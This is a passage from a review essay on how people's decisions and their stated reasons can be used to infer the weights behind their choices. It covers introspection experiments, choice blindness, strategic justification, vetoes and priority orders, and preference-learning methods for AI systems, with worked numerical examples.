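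On the 2007 film reviews, the chosen versions of three models agreed with the highlights slightly more than the originals did, by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, and their accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.6 points. On a dataset of hate speech, a simple word-based model gained 7 points of agreement but lost more than 9 points of accuracy. Two small language models on the same data gained 1 to 2.5 points of agreement and lost about 0.8 points of accuracy.

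Resck and colleagues argue that, for a fixed type of model, some trade-off between accuracy and agreement with the highlights is unavoidable, because closer agreement moves the model away from its most accurate setting. That holds for accuracy on the training data. On new data, a true reason can improve accuracy by ruling out weights that fit the training data only by chance, as it did in the worked examples.

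*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) points out that the standard measures of agreement compare individual words or parts of words, so they count a different phrase with the same meaning as a mismatch. Some also depend on a fixed cut-off for how much overlap counts as a match. A low score may therefore mean that the model found equally good evidence elsewhere in the text. A high score shows only that the model relies on the words people marked, which helps to recover their weights only if those words actually led to their decisions.

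## Do people's stated reasons report the weights behind their decisions?

Every method that learns from people's stated reasons assumes that those reasons have some connection to how they decided. Psychologists have tested that connection since at least the 1970s, with mixed results. People overlook influences they would not think of as reasons, such as where an item lay on a table, and they will explain choices they never made. But when they have compared options attribute by attribute, they can often say roughly how much each attribute mattered.

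### Influences that people overlook

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. On this view, their answers are correct only when the real cause is also a plausible one.

In one of their experiments, 52 people in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it had not.

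In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Pairs like "ocean–moon" raised the frequency of answers like "Tide" from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. About half of those who gave such an answer would have given it without the word pairs, so their reasons may well have been true. The experiment shows that the group's reasons left out a real influence, but not which students were wrong.

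A third experiment is closer to the problem of inferring weights. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Most of those who saw the warm version found these features attractive, and most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group insisted that they disliked the teacher because of these features, although it was his coldness that had made the features seem irritating. A grant committee could make the same mistake. If it likes an applicant, it may score the project higher on benefit and then sincerely cite benefit as its reason, which would leave the observer with both a distorted score and a false reason.

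Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, though they also say they were bad at predicting which influences would matter. Their experiments therefore don't show how often people are wrong about ordinary decisions. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, a 1981 critique, argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that their own data may reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted to hear. It also objects to one of their main arguments, that participants must be guessing because outsiders give the same explanations. Participants who knew their reasons would also agree with outsiders who guessed correctly.

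None of these experiments measured how much weight people gave to the things they did consider. The position of a pair of stockings is not an objective, so a shopper would not want an assistant to keep choosing the right-most item. Leaving such an influence out of a stated reason does little harm by itself. It does harm when an observer takes the reason given instead, such as better quality, as evidence of how much weight the shopper gives to quality.

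### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

In judgement analysis, a person judges many cases, and the researcher estimates the weights by fitting a weighted sum of the available information, known as cues, to those judgements. The researcher then asks the person how much each cue mattered and compares the two sets of weights. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) explain in *Noise and SJT* that the share of variation in the judgements that the cues account for measures how consistently the person uses them. They also say that these models are useful even when the models don't match the person's mental operations.

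Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early comparisons in 1971 and reported that people repeatedly overstated the importance of minor cues and understated their reliance on a few major ones. A foundation with weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) on benefit, speed and low cost might describe them as (0.39, 0.32, 0.29). This description ranks the objectives correctly but makes their weights look more equal than they are. Doherty and colleagues add that showing people their own fitted weights helps them learn complex tasks much better than telling them whether each judgement was correct, which suggests that people don't already know their weights accurately.

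A more recent comparison looks worse for self-reports. For a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between pairs of foods that varied on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. The attribute that mattered most in a person's choices was the one they ranked first in only 12.9% of cases, compared with about 11% if an attribute were picked at random. However, 27 choices are very few for estimating nine weights, so errors in the fitted weights could explain many of the mismatches.

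Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that self-insight studies compare two accounts of a person's policy, one inferred from their judgements and one they give themselves. Either account can be wrong, so a mismatch doesn't prove that people lack insight.

Stated reasons can also differ from reported weights because the two use different units. Analysts often report how much the total changes when an objective rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies across cases. Suppose the standard deviation among the foundation's proposals is 1 point for benefit, 2 for speed and 0.5 for low cost. Multiplying these by the true weights gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, so speed appears to matter most. The foundation would say that benefit matters most, and it would be right about the effect of each point. Speed affects the decisions more only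 because it varies more between proposals.

Many studies also assumed that everyone uses a weighted sum. Someone who rejects any project above a fixed cost cannot accurately describe that rule by dividing points among objectives.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. On three of the fifteen pairs, he used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected face instead, so that any reasons they gave for choosing it would be for a choice they had not made.

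Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%, at the time. The researchers put detection at no more than 26% even after counting everything participants reported in later interviews. Swaps between very different faces were noticed no more often than swaps between similar ones, although people with unlimited time to choose noticed more often. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

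The participants explained the swapped choices as fluently as the real ones. Three raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some explanations cited features that only the rejected face had, so those features could not have been the reason for the original choice. Others described the face the participant had originally chosen. For example, one mentioned a smile when the face in the participant's hand was solemn.

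Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swap but were too polite to say so. The effect also extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall and colleagues, 2010), shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then sampled it again while they explained their choice. The researchers had secretly switched the contents, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, they detected no more than half. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies the method to investments and pensions.

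These experiments show that a confident, detailed reason can be false and that its wording may not give it away. They don't show that people invent their reasons when nobody has tampered with the choice. Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility as a radical reading of their results, but the similarity between the two sets of explanations doesn't establish it, because a person could remember their reasons for a real choice and make up equally convincing ones for a choice they didn't make. The experiments also used choices that people may not have cared much about, and none measured weights.

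The immediate danger for an observer is a wrong record. Suppose the foundation prefers proposal A, with scores (8, 4, 2), to G, with scores (6, 7, 1), but a clerk records the opposite. If the board later reads the file and explains that it chose G because G was quicker, the explanation would seem to confirm the mistake. The observer would wrongly conclude that G's 3-point lead on speed outweighed A's leads on benefit and low cost, as it would under the earlier rival weights. Asking the board for its reason at the moment of decision, with the chosen option in view, would avoid this.

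### Recognising one's own weights

People may know more about their weights than they can put into numbers. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) showed people sets of weights fitted to different individuals' judgements, and people could often pick out their own.

Recognizing one's own weights is easier than describing them. Someone who knows only that they ignore cost can pick out the one profile with no weight on cost, without knowing how they trade benefit against speed. The test also requires weights already fitted to decisions, so it can confirm an estimate but can't replace those decisions. It could still help an observer who has several candidates. The foundation's six decisions fit the true weights, the rival weights and the speed-heavy weights, so the observer could show the board all three and ask which looks most like its policy.

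Doctors did less well at a similar task. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from descriptions of their own and other doctors' policies. They identified the policies they had stated themselves no better than those researchers had fitted to their behaviour. If a doctor can't recognise their own earlier description, their failure to recognise the fitted policy is little evidence that it is wrong. Doctors may find it hard to read any policy as a set of weights.

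### Reporting weights after a hundred choices

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people can report their weights. Its participants used their own weights, whereas those in the earlier mushroom experiment were given weights by the researchers. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, with nine attributes listed in a table. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered and how they had combined the attributes. Those choosing films had to watch a trailer for one of the films they chose, so their choices had a small consequence.

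The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices, including simple rules of thumb and the full weighted sum. They then compared the best-fitting weights with the weights the person reported.

| | Homes, same choices for all | Homes, random choices | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
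| Average error per weight, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report correctly. The second row shows that accuracy remained high without them. This accuracy also surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists, whose average prediction for the correlation was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more.

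People might have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' reports had an average correlation with the fitted weights of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. The researchers think direct introspection probably explains the difference, but accept that people may have drawn on other private knowledge, such as memories of past homes.

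This result partly fits Nisbett and Wilson's account. They expected people to be accurate when the real causes are noticeable and plausible, and a table of nine attributes makes the causes both. But their account has trouble explaining why people were more accurate about their own choices than outsiders who had seen the same choices and presumably shared the same general theories about homes and films.

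A high correlation can also hide errors that matter to an observer. The foundation describes its weights as (0.39, 0.32, 0.29), which have a correlation of almost exactly 1 with the true weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) because correlation ignores how widely each set of weights is spread. Yet under the described weights, proposal C, with scores (2, 9, 8), ranks well above A, while the foundation prefers A by 5.6 to 5.3. An optimiser using the described weights to allocate 10 points would still put them all on benefit, but if it had to choose between A and C, it would wrongly choose C.

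Morris and colleagues treat the fitted weights as the truth, so if someone's report was more accurate than the model, they would count the difference as the person's error. Their study therefore shows that reports agree with weights fitted to a long record of decisions, but it does not show that reports add anything to that record. Reports should be most useful to an observer who has seen only a few decisions, but these participants reported their weights after making a hundred choices, which may have helped them settle on a consistent policy.

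The participants also knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. The choices were repetitive, the stakes were low and there was little to be embarrassed about. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate, or less candid, when social bias affects a decision. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the many traits they measured reliably predicted it, so an observer with a single principal can't assume that the average applies to that person.

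### When the need for a reason changes the choice

People may know their reasons and prefer not to act on them openly. Ridout (2021), in *Choosing for the Right Reasons*, models a person who only makes choices they could justify. The person has a private preference and a set of acceptable preferences, which Ridout calls justifications. From any list of options, the person chooses their private favorite among those that rank first under at least one acceptable preference.

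Her main example involves three payments:

- a: $10 for the person, with a probability of 1/2
- b: $6 for a charity, for certain
- d: $24 for the charity, with a probability of 1/4

The person cares little about the charity but doesn't want to look selfish. To put numbers on the example, suppose that an acceptable preference must value a dollar to the charity as much as a dollar to oneself, but may take any attitude to risk. A cautious attitude can value each sum at its square root, and a risk-loving one can raise it to the power of 1.5. Multiplying by the probabilities gives these values:

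| Payment | Cautious attitude | Risk-loving attitude |
|---|---|---|
| a: perhaps $10 for oneself | 1.58 | 15.8 |
| b: certainly $6 for charity | 2.45 | 14.7 |
| d: perhaps $24 for charity | 1.22 | 29.4 |

When the choice is between a and b, the person takes a and can say that they like a gamble. When it is between a and d, they take a again and can say that they dislike long shots. When all three are available, neither excuse works, because a risk-loving person would choose d and a cautious one would choose b. If the person values a sum of money as a power of that sum, a beats b only when the power is above about 1.36 and beats d only when it is below about 0.79. No power meets both conditions, so the person has no excuse for taking a and has to give the money to charity.

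An observer who sees only the three-way choice will overestimate how much the person cares about the charity. An observer who believes the reasons given for the other two choices will conclude that the person both likes and dislikes risk. The person's concern for appearances makes the decision misleading in the first case and the stated reasons misleading in the other two.

Ridout shows how an analyst can still recover a person's preference by assuming that choices reflect it unless other choices show otherwise. Here the person chose a from both pairs, so a is the private favourite, and the switch in the three-way choice shows that a was not justifiable there. The method needs only pairwise choices, and three-way choices where the pairwise ones form a cycle.

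In her other example, the direct choice is misleading. A person who can watch film A either alone or beside a disabled stranger sits with the stranger. But the same person chooses film B alone over film A with the stranger, and film A alone over film B alone. These choices form a cycle. Under Ridout's method, they imply that the person prefers to avoid the stranger but does so only when a different film provides an excuse.

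This depends on people being willing to contradict themselves. Ridout notes that people who expect one observer to review all their choices may avoid the inconsistencies that would expose them. She therefore extends the model to groups in which each person chooses once, but this reveals the group's constraints, not any one person's weights. The film example comes from the most common choices in an experiment, and she acknowledges that ordinary differences in taste could also have produced them.

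### Estimating citizens' values from points and explanations

People's stated reasons can also conflict with their decisions when nobody is hiding anything. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) studies a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. In it, 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policy options and could explain their choices. Of these, 876 wrote 3,229 explanations in total. Annotators marked the values each explanation mentioned, and the researchers kept the five most common.

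To rank a person's values from the points alone, the method needs a table of which values are relevant to each option. This table starts out the same for everyone, and counts a value as relevant to an option if participants linked the two in at least 20 explanations in total. A value's score is the total number of points the person gave to the options it is relevant to.

In one example, a person divides 100 points among six options: 10 for having the municipality take the lead, 20 for letting inhabitants act for themselves, 30 for leaving it to the market, 20 for large-scale generation in a few places, none for energy storage and 20 for becoming a major energy supplier. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so it scores 100. Cooperation is relevant to every option this person supported except large-scale generation, so it scores 80, which leaves out the 20 points for that option.

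The method then uses the explanations to revise the table. If an explanation mentions one value but not another that ranks higher on points, the method assumes that the unmentioned value was irrelevant to that option for this person. Suppose the person explains only their support for large-scale generation and for becoming a supplier, and mentions only nature and landscape both times. Cost-effectiveness then loses the 40 points from those two options, and cooperation loses the 20 from one of them.

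| Value | Score from points | Score after explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 60 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Nature and landscape moves from third place to first. The explanations change the meaning the method assigns to the person's points, but not how many points the person gave to any policy.

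Another step deals with explanations that seem to contradict each other. If someone supports municipal control for the sake of leadership and local action for the sake of self-determination, leadership seems to matter more in the first explanation and self-determination in the second. The method treats each value as relevant only to the option for which the person mentioned it. When two values tie, the method uses the explanations to rank a value the person mentioned above one they did not. The combined method resolves contradictions between explanations first, then conflicts between explanations and points, then ties.

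These revisions rely heavily on what people leave unsaid. If someone thinks cost-effectiveness is too obvious to mention, it will drop out of their ranking. The revisions can also remove a link between a value and an option but never add one. For example, the starting table doesn't link cooperation to large-scale generation, so cooperation gains no points when someone says they support that option because it encourages cooperation.

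To test the rankings, two evaluators read participants' points and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. The researchers chose pairs of values that their methods ranked differently. Both evaluators gave a definite answer on 269 comparisons but agreed on only 122 (45%). Their kappa score was 0.247, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the points alone did.

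This support is weaker than it seems. The starting table linked cost-effectiveness to every option, so the points-only method ranked it first, or joint first, for every participant and could not have identified anyone who cared more about another value. The evaluators also read the participants' explanations, so they may have favoured any method that followed those explanations. Counting how often each person mentioned each value did almost as well as the combined method. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that asking the participants themselves would be better.

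The policy conclusions depend heavily on whether the ranking comes from points or explanations. On average, leadership ranked last by points, roughly level with self-determination, but first by explanations.

### Choosing whom to ask

Liscio and colleagues also propose asking follow-up questions to the people whose points and explanations disagree most. They measure disagreement by comparing how the points and the explanations rank each pair of values. A pair adds 2 to the distance if the two rankings put it in opposite orders, and 1 if only one of them has a tie. Five values make ten pairs, so the largest possible distance is 20.

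The person in the example has a distance of 10. Of this, 4 comes from explanations that put nature and landscape above cost-effectiveness and cooperation, contrary to the points. The other 6 comes from pairs of values that the person never mentioned, which count as ties. Someone with the same points whose explanations mentioned none of the five values would also have a distance of 10, despite contradicting nothing. The measure therefore doesn't separate people who contradict their points from people who leave values unmentioned, and in the experiment it tended to select people who had written few explanations.

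The follow-up question asks whether the software has correctly identified the values in the person's explanation. In each round, the researchers selected another 5% of participants, simulated their answers with the existing annotations, and used those answers to retrain the software. Selecting participants this way did no better than choosing them at random, either at improving the software or at estimating people's values. The question also would not uncover a mistaken or insincere reason, because a person can confirm that the software understood their reason even if that reason had no effect on their choice.

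### Should reasons correct choices, or choices correct reasons?

Liscio and colleagues use people's stated reasons to correct what their choices suggest about their values. They draw on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deliberating. If people have deliberated about their values, those values should appear in their explanations. There is also a practical argument for this approach, since the same choice can express several values and people sometimes fail to act on values they sincerely hold. A council that wants policies its citizens would endorse may care more about their considered reasons than about every inconsistency in how they divided their points.

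Others use people's choices to correct their stated reasons. Judgement analysts show people their fitted weights to help them understand their own policy, and Morris and colleagues score people's reports against their choices. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments and choice blindness support this approach, because they show how easily people produce a reason that had no effect on their decision. But Mindermann and Armstrong showed that researchers can't use behaviour alone to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

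Suppose the foundation says that low cost matters more than benefit. It has accepted A, with scores (8, 4, 2), and rejected E, with scores (3, 4, 9). The two are equally quick, but A leads by 5 points on benefit and E leads by 7 on low cost. If the statement were true, E would have the higher total, so either the statement or at least one of the decisions must be wrong.

Which is more likely depends on how often the foundation makes each kind of mistake. Suppose that its statements are wrong 20% of the time, that each decision is independently wrong 5% of the time, and that the observer has no other reason to suspect one of the three more than another. If we ignore the rarer cases with more than one mistake, the probability that only the statement is wrong is 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.18. The probability that only one decision is wrong is 0.8 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.08, doubled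 because it could be either decision. The odds are about 2.4 to 1 in favour of the decisions. If decisions were also wrong 20% of the time, the odds would be 2 to 1 in favour of the statement. Always trusting the same source would be a mistake in one of these cases, so it makes more sense to estimate each source's reliability in the setting at hand. The evidence suggests trusting reasons more when people have just compared clearly listed attributes, and less when something they didn't notice, or wouldn't admit to, could have affected the decision.

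The calculation assumes that mistakes in statements are independent of mistakes in decisions, and strategic justification breaks that assumption. In Ridout's example, the person who gives the money to charity could also say that they care about it. Their reason and decision would then agree, and both would mislead the observer in the same direction.

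## What if the principal does not use a weighted sum?

In a weighted sum, a high enough score on one objective can make up for a low score on another, but many principals don't decide this way. A hospital won't buy a dangerous device however cheap it is, and a busy committee may ignore differences it considers trivial. An observer can still fit weights to such decisions, and the weights may predict most of them, but their predictions can be badly wrong for the options an optimiser would choose.

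### A minimum standard

Suppose a medical charity scores proposals from 0 to 10 on benefit and safety. It rejects any proposal that scores below 4 on safety, and accepts any other that scores at least 5 on benefit. The safety rule is a veto, because no amount of benefit can make up for breaking it. An observer who doesn't know these rules sees the decisions on proposals H to M and fits an SVM to them. The fitted weights are 0.57 for benefit and 0.43 for safety, with a threshold of 5.29.

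| Proposal | Benefit | Safety | Fitted total | Charity's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 7 | 6 | 6.57 | accept |
| I | 6 | 8 | 6.86 | accept |
| J | 5 | 7 | 5.86 | accept |
| K | 6 | 3 | 4.71 | reject |
| L | 3 | 7 | 4.71 | reject |
| M | 4 | 5 | 4.43 | reject |
| N (new) | 10 | 2 | 6.57 | reject |

The fitted weights reproduce all six decisions. The charity then considers N, which is excellent except for its safety. N has the same fitted total as H, so the observer predicts that the charity will accept it, but the charity rejects it.

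Some other weights that fit the six decisions would have got N right, but no weights reproduce the charity's whole rule. The charity accepts a proposal with benefit and safety scores of (5, 4) and rejects ones with (10, 3) and (4, 10). The accepted proposal outscores the first rejected one only if the weight on benefit is below 1/6, and outscores the second only if that weight is above 6/7. Decisions can therefore reveal a veto, but only if the charity receives proposals like these. Applicants who know about a safety minimum will rarely submit proposals that fail it.

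If every combination of whole-number scores were equally common, the fitted rule would still match the charity's decision in 101 of 121 cases, or 83%. But an optimiser with 10 points to spend would put them all on benefit. The fitted total would be 5.7, which is above the threshold, but the charity would reject the plan because it scores zero on safety. The charity would have accepted a plan with 6 points on benefit and 4 on safety.

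### Priority orders and ignored differences

A principal with a strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, compares options on the most important objective and looks at the next one only to break a tie. If the charity put safety first, it would prefer a proposal with a safety score of 7 and a benefit of 1 to one with a safety score of 6 and a benefit of 10. With whole-number scores up to 10, a weighted sum produces the same ranking if safety has more than ten times the weight of benefit. If scores can take any value, no ratio of weights is large enough, because the lead on safety can be arbitrarily small. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* that no single reward function of any kind can represent such an order.

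People also simplify by ignoring small differences. Suppose a fund picks the project with the higher benefit score, unless the scores are within one point of each other, in which case it picks the faster project. Three proposals have benefit and speed scores of P (7, 2), Q (6, 5) and R (5, 8). The fund chooses Q over P and R over Q, because the benefits are close and the chosen project is faster. But it chooses P over R, because their benefits differ by two points. No total score can reproduce this cycle, because P would have to outscore R, R outscore Q, and Q outscore P.

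A veto is less disruptive than a cycle because a total score can still represent it, even though a weighted sum can't. The score only needs a very large penalty for falling below the minimum.

### The defence of linear models

The psychologist Paul Hoffman argued in 1960 that a weighted sum can be a useful model of a clinician's judgements even if the clinician doesn't use one. He called such a model "paramorphic", meaning it reproduces the judgements without describing the process behind them. Because a higher score on an objective rarely counts against an option, a weighted sum often gets most cases right even when the true rule contains thresholds or vetoes.

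*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) is also often cited in this defence. Its evidence is more about predicting outcomes, such as students' later grades, than about predicting judgements. Linear models with the best-fitting weights predicted outcomes better than clinical intuition did, and Dawes argues that even models with equal weights do so.

This robustness makes linear models good for prediction, but it also means that a model can predict well with the wrong weights. The foundation, for example, has weights of 0.5 on benefit, 0.3 on speed and 0.2 on low cost. If the three scores vary independently and by the same amount, totals computed with equal weights have a correlation of 0.94 with the true totals. But an optimiser using equal weights would count a point of low cost the same as a point of benefit, so it could put all 10 points into low cost.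 That would be worth 2.0 to the foundation, while putting them all into benefit would be worth 5.0.

High accuracy on past options also offers little protection when an optimiser picks something unlike them, such as the charity's plan with no safety.

### Inferring an order of priorities

Hüyük and colleagues replace the single total with several scores in order of priority, r₁, r₂ and so on. On each score, an option x can be significantly better than x′, significantly worse, or about the same. The probability that it is better is

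P(x better on rᵢ) = σ(αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x′) − εᵢ))

where σ is the logistic function, αᵢ measures how consistent the principal is, and εᵢ is how large a difference must be to count as significant. The formula for "worse" swaps x and x′, and "about the same" takes the remaining probability. With two scores, the probability of choosing x is

P(x preferred to x′) = P(better on r₁) + P(same on r₁) × P(better on r₂)

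The second score therefore matters only if the options are about the same on the first. The model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when there is a single score and ε = 0. It can also produce cycles. If α is 4 and ε is 1.5 for both benefit and speed, each of the fund's three choices among P, Q and R has a probability of about 88%.

The method searches for the scores, values of ε and order of priority that make the observed choices most probable. It can represent a minimum standard with a first score that stops rising once an option meets the minimum.

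Hüyük and colleagues tested this on simulated cancer treatment, in which each dose shrinks the tumour but also lowers the patient's white blood cell count. The simulated experts wanted the tumour to be as small as possible, provided the average count stayed above five. The researchers inferred rewards from 1,000 comparisons between courses of treatment, then used each inferred reward to train a policy, a rule for when to give a dose. They repeated the test with simulated experts who used a weighted sum.

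| Experts' true objective | Choices predicted by a single reward | Choices predicted by two ordered rewards | How often experts prefer the optimal policy to the single-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum count, then tumour size | 89.1% | 92.4% | 82.4% |
| Weighted sum | 97.0% | 96.9% | 52.4% |

In the first test, the single reward predicted nearly 90% of choices, but the experts usually preferred the optimal policy to the one trained on that reward. Ordered rewards did better. The experts preferred the optimal policy to the one trained on ordered rewards only 62% of the time, though Hüyük and colleagues report an error of 16 percentage points on that figure, from five runs. In the second test, where the single reward had the right form, the policy trained on it was nearly as good as the optimal one.

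The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the priority order. The single reward had to be a plain weighted sum, while the ordered rewards could level off at a cap. A single reward with a cap or a steep penalty might have closed part of the gap.

They also applied the method to liver transplants in the United States, using data on 3,942 organs and 4,070 waiting patients. The two objectives were benefit, the extra days a patient would live with the organ, and need, based on how soon the patient would die without it. With a single reward, a day of need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit, so a large enough benefit could outweigh any difference in need. The ordered rewards put need first, and almost no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than about 65 days. This fits American practice, which offers organs to the sickest patients first and lets their clinicians decline an offer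 to wait for a better one.

In another simulation, a decider had ten priorities, but using more than seven scores didn't improve the predictions. A low priority affects a choice only when the options tie on every higher priority, so someone who observes only the choices will learn little about it.

### Modelling how people simplify

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, keep a single total but let the value of an extra point vary. In their two-stage model, a person first edits each feature, for example by ignoring it or reducing it to "some" or "none", and then combines the results:

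P(x preferred to x′) = σ(Σᵢ [hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(x′ᵢ)])

The function hᵢ converts the value of feature i into points. If hᵢ(xᵢ) = wᵢxᵢ for every feature, the total is the usual weighted sum. A step in hᵢ represents a threshold, and a large enough step works as a veto. The function can also depend on another feature. For example, waiting time might count only for patients without dependents.

Cousins and colleagues derive this form from assumptions about ideal choice. The order in which the options appear must not matter. The probability of choosing x over x″ must follow from how each compares with x′. The effect of changing two features must follow from the effect of changing each alone, except where one feature sets the context for the others. Together with a technical condition, these assumptions exclude cycles like the fund's. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real people sometimes violate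 these assumptions.

The researchers used data from two earlier studies in which 55 people repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The features included the number of dependents, the years of life gained and, in one study, the number of alcoholic drinks per day. On average, each person made more than 300 usable choices. They also simulated five deciders, with 1,000 choices each, using rules that people had described in an earlier study. Under one rule, the kidney went to the patient with dependents. If both had dependents, it went to the one who would gain more years of life and, if they tied on that, to the one who had waited longer.

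The researchers fitted a separate model to each decider, trained it on 70% of the choices and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average accuracy for the two-stage model and some of the standard methods they compared it with.

| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
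| SVM | 89% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model was not meaningfully better than logistic regression, as Hoffman would have expected. It did better on the simulated deciders, whose rules were known not to be weighted sums, and it recovered parts of those rules, such as the waiting time at which a patient earned an extra point. The exception was a decider that counted how many features favoured each patient. That count depends on which patient is ahead on each feature but not by how much, so no fixed number of points for each value can reproduce it exactly.

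For one real participant, the two-stage model predicted 78% of choices and logistic regression 76%, a difference well within the variation between test runs. But in the two-stage model, unlike in logistic regression, having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one, and years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The accuracy figures can't show which model describes the person correctly, and Cousins and colleagues say that the two-stage model's explanations need testing with users.

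An accurate description of a shortcut also doesn't settle whether an AI system should copy it. Someone may treat one dependent the same as three on principle, or just to save effort. In an earlier version of the paper, Cousins and colleagues argue that shortcuts caused by fatigue or the framing of a question should be corrected, and that the model can help find them. As with the impatient board, choices alone don't show which shortcuts the person would endorse.

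### How a reason can reveal a veto

Suppose the medical charity explains that it rejected K, with a benefit of 6 and a safety score of 3, "because it failed the safety minimum". The observer now knows that there is a minimum above 3. It can't be higher than 6, because the charity accepted H. The observer can therefore predict that the charity will reject N, whose safety score is 2, however great its benefit, although the six decisions had led the observer to predict that the charity would accept N.

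The reason also means that K does not show how the charity trades benefit against safety, so the observer should leave K out when fitting the weights. An SVM fitted to the other five decisions gives benefit a weight of 0.67, up from 0.57 with K included, because part of the veto had appeared as weight on safety. The new weight is closer to the truth, since this charity places no value on safety above the minimum.

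The stated reason helps the observer only if they record it as a minimum safety score. If they instead used a contrast example that raised K's safety score to a typical 5, it would only require safety to have a large enough weight, and enough benefit could still make up for poor safety. "We rejected it because it was unsafe" could also describe either a veto or a low score that tipped the balance. The observer can find out which by asking whether the charity would have accepted K with a benefit of 10.

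A stated minimum may also be false, or the charity may make exceptions to it. The explanation can be checked against past decisions, because a single accepted proposal with a safety score of 3 or less would contradict it. If the explanation is correct and the charity says the minimum is 4, an optimiser with 10 points can put 4 on safety and 6 on benefit, and the charity will accept the plan.

### Can a single number represent a principal's values?

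A more basic objection is that some values can't be combined into any total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better but also not consider them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in the new country should make moving the better choice, but it may not. A single score can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one of them is larger.

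An observer who sees only decisions may never notice that a principal cannot compare two options. If a foundation can fund only one of two projects it finds impossible to compare, its choice will look like a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information about how people's values are structured. If the foundation explained, "we couldn't rank them, so we took the one that arrived first," the observer would know not to infer any weights from the choice.

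One proposal is to model decisions in three steps. A person evaluates the options separately on each value, combines the evaluations as far as possible, and then decides. The second step may produce a weighted sum, a priority order or a set of minimum standards, and it may leave some options unranked.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can still work within a limited task, though they don't expect the same score to work in other contexts. People buying groceries or planning a trip are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. If the AI system is also limited in what it can affect, a poorly learned score will do limited damage.

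This is a reasonable defence of a single score, but not of a weighted sum. The medical charity had a narrow task, and its rule could be written as one score with a large penalty for poor safety. Yet a plan the charity would reject still scored highest under the fitted weights. Even in a narrow task, the designer needs to ask about minimum standards before optimising the weights.

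## Do justifications improve the rewards learned by agents and robots?

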